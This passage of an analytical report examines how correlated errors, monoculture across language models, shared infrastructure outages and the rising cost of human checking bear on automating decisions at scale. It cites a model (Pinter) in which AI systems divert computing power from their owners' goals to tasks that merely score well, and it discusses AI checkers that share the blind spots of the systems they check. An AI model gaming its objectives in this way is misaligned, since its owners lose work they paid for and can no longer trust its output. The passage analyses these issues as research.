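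Separate decisions can go wrong when each department assumes that the other checks will stay in place. Suppose a human reviewer and a software filter each miss 10 per cent of dangerous orders, independently, so that 1 per cent get past both. One department considers dropping the reviewer and calculates that the miss rate will rise by nine points, to 10 per cent. Another considers dropping the filter and gets the same answer. Each may be right that the saving justifies that increase. But if both go ahead, every dangerous order gets through, an increase of 99 points.

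Rasmussen's model is persuasive but hard to test. After an accident, anyone can describe a drift towards the boundary, wherever that turns out to have been. Organisations that drop protections they never needed have no accident, so nobody investigates them. The model gives a reason to track how much margin is left, but it doesn't show that any particular cut was a mistake.

Drift can happen even when an organisation tests every change. A *non-inferiority test* checks whether a new version is worse than the old one by no more than a set tolerance. Drug companies use such tests when it would be unethical to give patients a placebo, and software firms can use them to test a cheaper version of a program. But each new version becomes the standard for the next, so small losses can add up, an effect called *biocreep* in drug trials. If a system errs 2 per cent of the time and twenty successive changes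 each add 0.15 percentage points, its error rate rises to 5 per cent, even though each change is within a tolerance of 0.2 points.

A rise in the error rate to 5 per cent can be worthwhile, depending on how much the changes save. If an error costs $1, each change costs 0.15 cents a unit in extra errors. Twenty changes that each saved 0.2 cents a unit would be worth making. If each saved only 0.1 cents, none would be worth making, and together they would lose $10 million a year on a billion units. The test cannot distinguish the two cases, because it compares error rates without counting the savings.

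Testing on more units can make a slightly worse version more likely to pass. With 10,000 units for each version, the comparison is so noisy that a version 0.15 points worse would pass a conventional test only about 8 per cent of the time. With 10 million, it would pass almost every time, because the firm can be confident that the loss is below 0.2 points. The same data would also show that the new version is worse, so a large firm has no excuse for missing the trend. It could compare every version with the original as well as the latest one. In the example, the second change would then fail, because the two changes together add 0.3 points.

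*Bio-creep in Non-inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated long series of drug trials and found that this kind of decline was rare, except when the effect of the comparison drug changed from one trial to the next. Slightly worse versions should turn up more often when a firm is cutting costs, because it picks each change for being cheaper, whereas drug researchers are usually hoping for something better. *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) examined updates to medical software that learns from data. It found that some reasonable-looking approval rules would let performance decline in the same way, and it presented others designed to limit the decline.

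### Reputation and distrust of machines

A firm can also be too careful. Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) explains one reason for care: a firm that earns a good profit from returning customers will not cheat them if it would lose more profit later than it would save now. If a firm has a million customers worth $30 a year each, a tenth of them are worth $3 million a year, so a cut that saves $2 million is not worthwhile if it is likely to drive that tenth away for good. This should restrain large firms most, because a scandal over one unit can damage the reputation of all the others.

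The evidence on how strongly reputation restrains firms is mixed. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Defects on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that drug and car companies that recalled products lost far more in share value than the recalls cost them directly. When Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988, they found little evidence of significant losses. Customers also have to find out about a defect before it can hurt a firm's reputation, and GM's customers did not find out for about a decade.

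People may judge machines more harshly than they judge other people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this *algorithm aversion*. Participants could bet on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) estimated from a Chinese survey that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

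*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), however, found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible, since most of the participants had not seen the algorithm fail. But when a system handles millions of units, somebody will see it fail every day.

Aversion can make a firm reject a machine that would be worthwhile for everyone. Return to the running example with a firm that bears all its losses, and suppose that customers punish it twice as hard for a machine's error as for an employee's, so that the machine's errors cost it $100 each. A person costs the firm $7 a unit, including $2 for errors. The machine costs 50 cents plus $100 times its error rate, so the ceiling falls from 13 per cent to 6.5 per cent. The firm would turn down a machine that errs 8 per cent of the time, although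 at the true price of $50 an error it would save $2.50 a unit. (This treats the extra punishment as business that moves to a rival, which is a loss to the firm but not to everyone.)

Customers can punish only the errors they notice and can trace to a machine. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian will be in the news, so its maker has good reason to demand more reliability than the simple calculation requires. A customer who misses a return deadline because of a wrong automated reply may blame the post or themselves, so the shop has much less reason to improve.

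## Do errors average out when one system makes millions of decisions?

The break-even error rate is an average. A rate of 1 per cent means an average of 10,000 mistakes per million decisions, but the actual number can vary from week to week. When a thousand employees make the decisions, it usually stays close to the average because few of their mistakes have the same cause. One employee may be tired, while another has misread a rule. Copies of one program have the same flaws, so a flaw that produces a wrong answer in one case tends to produce it in every similar case until somebody notices. Errors that tend to occur together because they share a cause are called *correlated errors*.

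### How far the total can stray from the average

Score each decision 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the chance of an error is p, the variance of one score, a standard measure of spread, is p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between any two errors. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if both decisions are always right or wrong together. The variance of the total is the sum of the N separate variances, plus ρp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ways of pairing one decision with another:

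variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and is roughly how far the total tends to be from its average. The table uses an error rate of 1 per cent.

| Decisions | Average number of errors | Standard deviation if errors are independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
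| 100 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 million |

Independent errors average out. If each of a million decisions has a 1% chance of error, the total number of errors will nearly always be between 9,700 and 10,300. With a correlation of only 0.01 between errors, the standard deviation is about as large as the average total, and making more decisions doesn't reduce it relative to that average. A correlation this weak hardly matters over a hundred decisions, but it accounts for almost all of the uncertainty over a million.

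Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day. On 99 days in 100 it errs 0.9 per cent of the time, and on the other day, perhaps after a faulty update, it errs 10.9 per cent of the time. The average error rate is 1 per cent, and the correlation between errors on the same day is 0.01. The system makes 9,000 errors on an ordinary day and 109,000 on a bad one. A manager who tests it for 30 days has a 74 per cent chance of seeing only ordinary days.

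Employees' errors are not fully independent either. If 1,000 employees make 1,000 decisions each, with a correlation of 0.01 between errors by the same person and zero between errors by different people, the standard deviation is about 330. A confusing manual or a rushed holiday season would also link the errors of different employees, and a correlation of 0.0001 between them would raise the standard deviation to about 1,000. That is still a tenth of the figure for the single system.

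### Why the spread matters if the average is the same

A firm that loses $50 on each error and can always pay has no financial reason to care whether errors cluster, because it loses an average of $500,000 a day either way. Suppose instead that it has only $3 million available for claims. An ordinary day costs $450,000, but a bad day costs $5.45 million, of which $2.45 million goes unpaid. The firm now pays an average of $475,500 a day, or 95 per cent of the losses it causes. It has unintentionally become partly judgment-proof, which raises its break-even error rate. Insurance could cover the difference, although insurers are wary of claims that arrive together.

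When errors arrive together, so do complaints. Suppose every error leads to a complaint and a team can handle 12,000 a day. The team would never fall behind if errors were independent, but one bad day would leave it with 97,000 unhandled complaints. It could clear only 3,000 of these on each ordinary day, so the backlog would last more than a month. Handling every complaint on the bad day itself would take nine times as many staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on the other 99 days.

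### Algorithmic monoculture

Errors can also be correlated across firms if many use the same system. Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can make decisions worse overall even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement and nothing has broken down.

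Suppose two firms are hiring from a pool with one outstanding applicant, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's recruiters would independently spot this applicant half the time. A program would do so 70 per cent of the time, but when it fails it ranks the applicant last, so it fails for every firm that uses it. The chance that one of the firms hires the applicant is 75 per cent if both rely on their recruiters and 70 per cent if both use the program. Yet once both use the program, neither firm would want to be the only one to go back to its recruiters, because its own chance of hiring the applicant would fall from 35 per cent to 32.5 per cent.

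The loss here is small, and it would disappear if the program were right more than 75 per cent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on how much one kind of hiring market can lose this way, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare in such a market.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Firms could avoid monoculture by choosing different suppliers, but only if the suppliers' models fail on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models and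 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Newer studies have found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

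The factor in square brackets in the variance formula also determines the value of such a vote. A panel of N models whose errors have correlation ρ carries about as much information as N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models judging other systems' work, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation on forecasting questions of 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 forecasts, and cites a typical range of 0.1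 to 0.3 for human forecasters. One of the three models was GPT-4o, which is now old.

Some of this agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others, which *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out will make two models fail together more often than they would by chance. Suppose no model misses the easy half of the questions, while every model has a 20 per cent chance of missing each of the others. Two models will then both be wrong on 2 per cent of all questions, instead of the 1 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated. Their errors have a correlation of 0.11, although neither model has influenced the other. Difficulty alone cannot explain why models choose the *same* wrong answer, but some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

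This objection weakens the claim that AI companies are making their models too alike, but it matters less to a firm that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. If both models tend to fail on hard questions, the second gives little help there, whatever the reason. The reviewer and the filter in the earlier example each missed 10 per cent of dangerous orders, and because their errors were independent, 1 per cent got past both. With a correlation of 0.26 between their errors, 3.3 per cent would get past both. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. Yet mixing families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8 per cent to 8.9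 per cent, and with another method the share rose slightly. When one AI model checks another, a more accurate second model would probably help more than a less similar one.

These studies compare different models on the same question, but the ρ in the variance formula is the correlation between one system's errors on different questions. It will vary with how similar the questions are. A firm would have to estimate it from its own records, and a short run of records may not include a day with many errors.

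### One person, refused everywhere

For a job applicant, it matters how many employers make the same mistake about them. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring the share of people whom every decision-maker turns down. Kim and colleagues estimated this share by having 20 language models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When the firms used language models picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same people and 75 per cent would get none.

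Some of those applicants were presumably wrong for the job, so it would not be an error for every employer to reject them. The simulation's results also change when each firm has only one vacancy. The same number of people then find work whichever models the firms use, and those hired under a single shared model get jobs they like better because they have more offers to choose from. But applying widely helps less under a shared model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model. A shared model therefore helps applicants it rates highly and those who can apply to only a few firms, but it hurts anyone it underrates, because they can't make up for it by applying elsewhere.

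Employers did best in these simulations when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models shared more errors than randomly selected models did, but they were accurate enough to make up for it.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

Firms that rent language models can also unknowingly depend on the same equipment. On 3 September 2026, three of the best-known AI services failed within two hours of each other, which Walker (2026) called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. The times and explanations below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

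| Service | Disruption (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13:23 to 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | From 13:30, for up to about three and a half hours | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 14:43 to 15:17, then a further period of errors | A routing error |

Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Claude and Grok may well have had one, because SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent more than 300 megawatts of capacity at a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. But the apology did not name the partners, and Anthropic did not name a supplier. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports a suggestion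 from users that people leaving Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. OpenAI's explanation does not support this, but a backup can fail this way exactly when people need it.

The outages may also have overlapped by coincidence. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 90-day availability of 99.64 per cent for ChatGPT and 99.4 per cent for Claude. If their failures were independent, both would be down together for about three minutes in 90 days. ChatGPT's routing error alone overlapped with Claude's outage for 34 minutes, about as much as independent failures would produce in three years. Since outages tend to last a while, an overlap of that length every few years would not be surprising. Overlaps should also become more common if outages do. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) counts 51 days of serious disruption across four AI services in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year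 earlier, though some of the rise may come from having more users to report problems.

A firm that used Claude and kept ChatGPT as its backup could have lost both for half an hour. CircleID notes that separate failures that happen at the same time can do much the same damage as a shared one.

The clearest case of shared dependence that summer was within OpenAI. On 23 July, a failure during network maintenance at one of its suppliers disrupted ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the service that other firms use to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) reported that the supplier's automatic protection against cyberattacks then caused a second wave of disruption.

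### Found once, corrected everywhere

Correlated errors are easier to fix than independent ones because a single correction can remove them all. Suppose the online shop's program gives the wrong return deadline for coats. Once somebody notices, an engineer can correct it for every later customer. The shop can also search its records for everyone who received the wrong date and write to them. If its staff had made the same number of mistakes through inattention, there would be no single fault to correct. If they had misunderstood the rule, the shop would have to retrain about 70 people and then their replacements.

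This advantage grows with scale. If the shop checks one reply in a hundred and the checker always recognises the mistake, an average of 100 customers will receive it before a checker sees it, however many replies the shop sends each day. A large shop therefore finds the flaw sooner than a small one, after misleading no more people, but it misleads more people while it fixes the flaw.

The Claude outage shows how fast a repair can be when the failure is obvious. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notices, shows that Anthropic had identified the cause within 15 minutes of its first notice. It restored all the affected models within three hours. A wrong return deadline could go unnoticed for far longer, because customers believe it. GM's faulty ignition switch was also a single shared flaw, and GM took about a decade to act on it.

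A correction that reaches every copy at once can also harm them all. In another incident, OpenAI traced a disruption of ChatGPT, Codex and its service for other firms to an update that was incompatible with one of its internal systems. Firms can reduce this risk by trying each change on a small share of copies first, but the old error then stays in the rest for longer.

The advantage is also weaker across companies. If a thousand firms rent one model, its supplier can correct a mistake for all of them, but if they use ten models that make the same mistake, as the measurements above suggest they often would, ten suppliers have to find and correct it separately.

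## How much checking is worth paying for, and does scale make it cheaper?

A firm can correct a shared mistake everywhere only after somebody finds it, and finding mistakes costs money. The firm can check every output before it takes effect, or it can test the program on a sample of cases and then trust it with the rest. Checking every output costs k per output, so a firm with a thousand times the volume pays a thousand times as much. Testing the program costs about the same at any volume, because the accuracy of an estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of outputs. Scale therefore lowers the cost per output of testing, but not of checking every output.

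### Deming's all-or-none rule

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, set out a rule for when a factory should inspect the parts it buys, which is explained in SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005). Inspecting a part costs k, and using a defective one costs L. If the probability that a part is defective is p, using it without inspection costs p × L on average, so inspection is cheaper when p is greater than k/L. If an inspection costs $1 and a defect costs $50, the cut-off is 2 per cent. When every part is equally likely to be defective, the factory should inspect all of them or none.

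One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit, at 30 cents each. Repairing a set with a defective circuit cost $30, so testing every circuit would have saved money only if more than 1 per cent were defective. The actual rate was 0.015 per cent, so the tests wasted almost 30 cents a circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents or correct a mistake later for $500. Checking every transaction would save money if more than 0.05 per cent contained mistakes. The error rate was 0.1 per cent, so the store should have checked them all.

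The rule applies to one kind of part at a time and depends on several assumptions. The factory tests every finished product before shipping it, and the product always fails if the part is defective and always passes if the part is sound. The factory also has spare parts to replace defective ones. Finally, the defect rate must be stable. The factory can know this only by continuing to inspect a few parts, so some inspection is needed even when the rule's answer is to inspect nothing.

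Some of these assumptions fail for automated replies to customers. No final test catches a wrong reply before the customer sees it, so L is the harm it does and not just the cost of a repair. The checker may also miss mistakes. If a $1 check catches only half of them, the cut-off doubles to 4 per cent. A firm that bears a quarter of the losses will use a cut-off of 8 per cent even with a perfect checker, because a $50 error costs it only $12.50.

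Errors are also rarely spread evenly. Suppose that 5 per cent of queries are complicated, and the program gets 20 per cent of those wrong but only 0.5 per cent of the others. The overall error rate is about 1.5 per cent, which is below the 2 per cent cut-off, so a manager who knew only the average would check nothing. Checking only the complicated queries would cost 5 cents and prevent 50 cents of losses per query, averaged over all queries. The all-or-none rule still works if the firm applies it to each group separately.

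When a firm uses a sharp cut-off to decide whether to check, improving a program can let more mistakes reach customers. Suppose a program errs 2.1 per cent of the time and the firm checks everything, so almost no mistakes reach customers. An update then reduces the error rate to 1.9 per cent, and checking is no longer worth its cost. The firm stops checking, and customers start to receive 19 wrong answers in every thousand. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar jumps in a model of workers who can hand tasks to an AI. A small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can switch the worker from checking the AI's output to accepting it unchecked.

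### What a saving can pay for

If a machine saves 10 cents a unit and a person charges $1 to check one, the saving can pay for checks on at most one unit in ten. This limit is the saving per unit divided by the cost of a check (s/k), so volume does not affect it. At a billion units the firm saves $100 million, but checking them all would cost $1 billion. The online shop saves 4 cents a reply and pays 15 cents to check one, so the saving would cover checks on about a quarter of its replies. A machine that saves very little per unit therefore has to be reliable enough to work mostly unchecked.

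A larger saving changes this. In the running example, a person costs $5 a unit and makes errors worth another $2, while the machine costs 50 cents. Without checks, the machine is worth using only if its error rate is no more than 13 per cent. Suppose instead that a perfect $1 check finds every error and a person then redoes the work. Ignoring fixed costs, the firm pays $1.50 for every unit plus $7 for each one the machine got wrong, so it gains as long as the machine errs less than 79 per cent of the time. The limit is this high because the check catches the machine's mistakes before they reach anyone. If the check catches only half the errors, the limit falls to 19 per cent. So how reliable the machine has to be can depend far more on the quality of the checking than on volume.

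### What testing can find

To test a program, a firm needs *labels*, which are judgements by a person (or some other trusted source) on whether each output was right. Suppose the current version errs 2.0 per cent of the time and the firm wants to know whether a cheaper version errs more. Statisticians usually ask for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. By those standards, the number of labels needed for each version is roughly

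n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates.

| Rise to detect | Labels per version | Cost of testing both at $1 a label |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 2.1% | 315,000 | $630,000 |
| 2.0% to 2.5% | 13,800 | $27,600 |
| 2.0% to 3.0% | 3,800 | $7,600 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. This matters most for small savings, because a small rise in errors can cancel them. The earlier method saved a tenth of a cent per use and each error cost $1, so a rise of 0.1 percentage point would cancel the saving. A firm that uses the method 10 billion times a year saves $10 million and can easily spend $630,000 to find out whether errors have risen that much. A firm that uses it 10 million times saves only $10,000. It could barely afford to detect a rise to 3 per cent, and a rise that large would cost it ten times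 what it saved, so it has to decide whether to adopt the method without being able to check that it saves money.

Careful design can shrink this advantage. If the firm gives both versions the same queries, it needs labels only where their answers differ. Suppose they differ on 0.5 per cent of queries, and exactly one answer is right whenever they do. About 39,000 queries would then be enough, and a person would have to judge only about 200 of them. This works when a program picks a reply from a menu, but it is much less useful when the program writes its own, since two correct replies will seldom use the same words.

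Large firms also tend to change their systems often. If a firm made twenty updates a year and labelled 315,000 outputs from each version for every update, it would spend $12.6 million a year on tests, more than the $10 million it was trying to protect.

### Failures too rare to test for

A program can pass thousands of tests and still have a failure rate above zero. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a firm can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the *rule of three*). After 300 such trials, the rate could still be 1 per cent. The rule needs a reasonably long record, which a few years at the cargo warehouse could not provide.

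Baudin (2017) describes the same problem for a factory whose supplier has never sent a defective part, and recommends a rule devised by the mathematician Laplace. If all defect rates seemed equally likely at the start, then after L perfect deliveries the chance that the next one is perfect is (L + 1)/(L + 2). This chance is about 67 per cent after one delivery and 99 per cent after about a hundred.

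To show that fewer than one reply in a million is dangerous, the online shop would need to label three million replies and find no dangerous ones. At $1 a label, that would cost $3 million, and the shop could still be sending up to 50 dangerous replies a year.

Aircraft control software has to meet a far stricter standard. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. For one program, Butler and Finelli projected how quickly removing faults would lower the failure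 rate, and estimated that the last fault testers needed to remove would take 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Many office tasks are closer to this than to flying a plane, since a computer can replay a year of customer queries overnight. But somebody still has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

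Later work on software safety reaches similar conclusions. Littlewood argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims about software reliability can be justified scientifically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

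Very large operators can partly escape this limit. A million copies running continuously would accumulate 10 billion hours in about 14 months, so their owner could measure a failure rate too low to measure in a laboratory, but only by letting the failures happen to customers first. A firm that will not do this needs other grounds for confidence, such as a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, or a limit on the damage one error can do. For example, the shop might let its program answer questions about refunds but require a person to approve any refund over $200.

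### A model in which checking falls behind

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the cost of checking will become the main limit on what the economy gains from AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They rank tasks by difficulty, i, from 0 to 1. Automating a task costs i/K, where K combines computing power and accumulated knowledge. Firms automate a task when this cost is below the human wage, w, so the share of tasks worth automating rises in proportion to K until it reaches 100 per cent.

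The cost of checking a task is w × t/S. Here t is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, which ranges from milliseconds for a programming error to years for an investment, and S is the checkers' accumulated experience. People can afford to check a task when this cost is below a budget, B. The two conditions divide all work into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
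|---|---|---|
| Cheaper for machines | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Cheaper for people | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top. It does not lower the cost of checking and may raise it, because people gain experience by doing the routine work that machines take over. In the model, if machines take over half of that work and no training replaces it, experience eventually falls by half and the cost of checking doubles. Catalini and colleagues call this the *missing junior loop*. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models a single organisation that faces the same problem. The organisation builds no checking skill when even the first unit isn't worth its cost during a disruption, which is when skill would be most useful. In this sense, human skill is a safety margin like the warehouse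 guard, and a manager can cut it just as easily.

Catalini and colleagues also explain why firms would use machines in the runaway risk zone. Suppose a machine errs 3 per cent of the time, each error costs $50, and a perfect check costs $1. Skipping the check causes an average loss of $1.50. A firm that bears a quarter of that loses 37.5 cents but saves $1, so it gains 62.5 cents, while everyone else loses $1.125. This is the all-or-none rule with the firm's share of the loss, φL, in place of the full loss, L. In the paper's version, the firm cuts its checking budget to the minimum as its liability approaches zero.

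In the same calculation, a firm that runs more machines chooses a larger checking budget because it has more to lose from unchecked work. The paper gives this more encouraging result less attention. The result assumes that the cost of checking does not grow with volume, as with testing a program. It would not hold if the firm had to check every unit.

The widening gap between what machines can do and what people can check is largely built into Catalini and colleagues' model. They derive that automation spreads to every task as K grows without limit, and that a loss of experience reduces the share of work people can afford to check. But they assume that K keeps growing, that machines displace the work that trains people, and that computing power does not make human checking cheaper. They also take wages and the checking budget as given in the core model, and they do not estimate how fast either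 cost is changing.

They recognise that the gap could close. Some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are far easier to check than to find, and better monitoring tools could shorten t. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) similarly expects high checking costs to matter less as evaluation tools improve, if the costs are high only because nobody has invested in such tools. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes a related point about scientific papers. An author structures an argument once, but making it easy to follow helps every reader who wants to check it. Scale helps here because the same improvement saves time on every check.

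The closest to a rival model is in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026). In it, AI systems may divert computing power from the work their owners want to tasks that merely score well. This costs the owners money, so they have their own reason to pay for checks. Pinter finds that spending more on verification does not necessarily make people better off. When every firm checks more, wages rise, useful work by the AI becomes less profitable, and some of the diversion returns. Moving money from computing capacity into checking can still make people better off if firms do it together. Both papers conclude that firms ignore the risks they impose on others, but Pinter's gives less reason to assume that any extra checking is worth its cost.

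There is some evidence that liability has the predicted effect. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) reports that doctors still review what AI writes about their patients, and that lawyers check AI-written briefs before filing them because courts have punished lawyers who submitted invented citations. These punishments give lawyers more reason to check, even though checking is no cheaper than before.

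### Do people notice rare mistakes?

People are poor at watching for something that hardly ever happens, though this report has so far mostly assumed a perfect checker. An employee who takes 30 seconds to check each of the online shop's replies will see an error about every 50 minutes if the program is wrong 1 per cent of the time, but only about one a day if it is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time.

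In a visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers missed the object they were looking for 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained it, and 30 per cent of the time when only one in a hundred did. If checkers behave the same way, each check on a more reliable machine is worth less, both because there are fewer errors to find and because people find a smaller share of them. With a 30 per cent miss rate, the error rate at which a $1 check for a $50 error pays for itself rises from 2 per cent to 2.9 per cent.

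Checkers also tend to defer to machines. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on *automation bias*, which leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes this bias to people watching a process less closely once a machine is handling it.

There is less evidence about people who review the output of language models. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for signs that reviewers of AI-written code were getting used to it. It found a change in their behaviour over time but no decline in the wording of their reviews. The change is a warning sign at most, because it does not show how many errors the reviewers missed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the amount of AI output will overwhelm reviewers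 long before the output becomes too difficult for them to understand. It quotes Anthropic's prediction that if people cannot keep up with the code Claude writes, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development".

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research finding that people rely on a machine less blindly when its answer is easy to verify, or when they have to decide for themselves before they see it. But deciding first means doing the work again, which at the online shop would cost 5 cents a reply, a cent more than the program saves. A cheaper remedy is to plant known errors among the real outputs, as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. This keeps checkers alert and measures how many errors they catch. If one item in fifty is planted, checking costs only about 2 per cent more.

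### Can one AI check another?

An AI checker could make it cheap to check every unit. If a check costs 1 cent instead of $1 and works as well, the error rate that justifies checking every unit falls from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent when an error costs $50, so checking everything becomes worthwhile for almost any system. Catalini and colleagues warn that relying on an AI checker creates false confidence, because it is likely to share the blind spots of the machine it checks. Their model includes a large penalty for such shared errors, but they assume its size rather than estimate it.

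The correlated errors described earlier support this warning. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in two rough numerical estimates from the same small model had a correlation of 0.91. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a cheaper kind of AI judge made mistakes in the same places as language models, so using the cheap judge first and sending doubtful cases to a language model gained little.

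Asking for the answer in a different form may help a little. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into precise specifications. On one set of tasks, two wrong specifications were wrong in the same way 25 per cent of the time when they were in the same formal language, and 22 per cent of the time when they were in different ones. On another set, the figures were 10 per cent and 6 per cent.

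But an AI checker can be useful without being independent, because it costs so little. Suppose the machine in the running example gets 4 per cent of its answers wrong. An AI checker costs 1 cent per answer and flags 60 per cent of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the correct ones. A person then checks each flagged answer for $1 and catches every error among them.

| Method | Cost of checking per unit | Losses prevented per unit | Errors that get through |
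|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | $0 | $0 | 4% |
| A person checks everything | $1.00 | $2.00 | None |
| AI checks everything, a person checks what it flags | $0.08 | $1.20 | 1.6% |

Leaving aside the cost of redoing the work, the AI checker is the best choice, with a gain of $1.12 a unit against $1 for checking everything by hand. Of the units it does not flag, 1.7 per cent are wrong, which is below the 2 per cent cut-off for paying a person to check them too. This is worthwhile for everyone, but customers who used to receive no errors now receive 16 in every thousand units. Cheap checking can therefore reduce errors at a firm that used to check nothing and increase them at one that used to check everything.

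The method depends on how often the checker raises false alarms, since each one takes up a person's time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) addresses this with OSVerify, which separates proposing errors from confirming them. It aims to filter out invalid scientific solutions while keeping the valid ones for experts to review. Human experts confirmed some of what OSVerify found when applied to mathematical papers and open conjectures.

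### Ford's experienced engineers

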